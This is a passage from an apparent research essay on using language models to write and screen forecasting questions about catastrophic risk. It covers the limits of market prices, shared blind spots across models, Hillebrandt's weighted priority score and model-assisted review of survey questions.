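Changes in market price also understate how much people learn when an event doesn't happen. Of the cruxes in CruxBench, 64.2% resolved "no" because the deadline passed without the event. Traders may have lowered their estimates a little each day as the deadline approached, in which case the price would barely move on the last day. Most questions about warning signs of catastrophe will hopefully also resolve "no" in this way.

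### Risks that have no market price

Dai and colleagues dropped any window in which the price stayed within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. This was reasonable, because a move from 1% to 2% has a KL divergence of 0.0056 bits, nearly as much as the average for random timing and about 20 times as much as a move from 50% to 51%. But the expert medians for an AI catastrophe, from 0.08% to 10%, all fall in the excluded range.

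Few people would trade in markets on distant catastrophes, because they would have to tie up their money for decades and could never collect on a bet on human extinction. The price would therefore be a poor measure of what informed people believe.

An organiser could ask a panel, instead of the market, for forecasts just before and just after each crux resolves. She would still need many cruxes for the average to be informative, so this method would be better for comparing sources of questions than for choosing between individual questions. For quicker results, she could mix model-written cruxes with cruxes from expert interviews, hide which is which, and have superforecasters make conditional forecasts for all of them.

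### Shared blind spots

Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. Dai and colleagues compared the eight models' cruxes for the same ultimate question and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.75, where 1 means identical. The details varied more. Among very similar pairs in which both cruxes had a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers. An organiser who pools the models' suggestions may therefore get several versions of one idea rather than the different ideas needed for diverse coverage.

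This similarity arises partly because the test gave every model the same articles. Models that start from different material, such as interviews with sceptics and worried experts, might produce a more varied pool. But if none of them writes a question about a particular route to disaster, a model that filters their questions will probably not detect the gap, and filtering cannot add the missing question.

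Experts who review a shortlist of forecasting questions written or screened by a language model can remove bad questions, but they may not realise what is missing. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026), a study of model-written items for psychological tests, points out that the choice of model makes some items more likely to appear than others before any screening begins. The screening method then changes which items experts see. The same would apply to forecasting questions.

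Organisers can reduce the danger by adding some rejected questions at random, as McCaslin and colleagues did. Hillebrandt's system publishes the questions it discards along with their scores, so readers can look for mistakes.

### Models that select questions about catastrophic risk

Hillebrandt's system seems to come closest to automating question selection for catastrophic risk, though it was not built for an expert survey. It started from six sources on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research and AI governance, and cut more than 300 candidate questions to 16. Some of the counting is unclear, because the figures for individual sources add up to only 122 candidates. For the cybersecurity source, a quality filter cut 75 candidates to 15, a priority score cut those to five, and later checks left three.

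The priority score is a weighted average of six ratings from 0 to 100, all of which come from a model:

$$0.25\,I + 0.25\,N + 0.20\,T + 0.10\,(S_1 + S_2 + S_3)$$

$I$ is importance for decisions, $N$ is how little others have studied the question, and $T$ is how feasible it is to forecast. The three $S$ terms are higher if the question will resolve soon, if the event would be sudden, and if it would come without warning. At most three questions per topic can pass. Other agents then act as hostile reviewers, looking for loopholes and repairing or rejecting questions.

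Unlike FutureSearch's filters, this score includes relevance to decisions, but feasibility and speed can outweigh it. A question about an engineered pandemic by 2060 might get 100 for importance, 80 for neglect, 20 for feasibility, 0 for speed and 90 for each of the last two ratings, which would give it a score of 67. A question about whether a company will publish a safety report next year might get 60, 70, 90, 100, 80 and 50 on the same ratings, for a score of 73.5. The model also rates importance without making conditional forecasts, so the score does not measure how far an answer would change anyone's estimate of the risk. The questions have deadlines in late 2027, and there is no evidence yet on how well the system chose.

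Organisers of expert surveys have so far used language models for smaller tasks. Murphy and colleagues use them alongside human judges to score the reasons panellists give for their forecasts, but do not list models as a source of questions.

Models can also check a draft questionnaire. Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Question Evaluation at Scale*, had a language model assess 118 draft survey questions with a standard checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions, and compared its answers with those of an expert and several novices. Agreement varied considerably across checklist items. The model was notably less likely than the expert to spot some risks to data quality, especially social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Surveys on catastrophic risk are exposed to this bias when respondents work at AI companies or have publicly committed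 to an estimate, so a person should still check for it.
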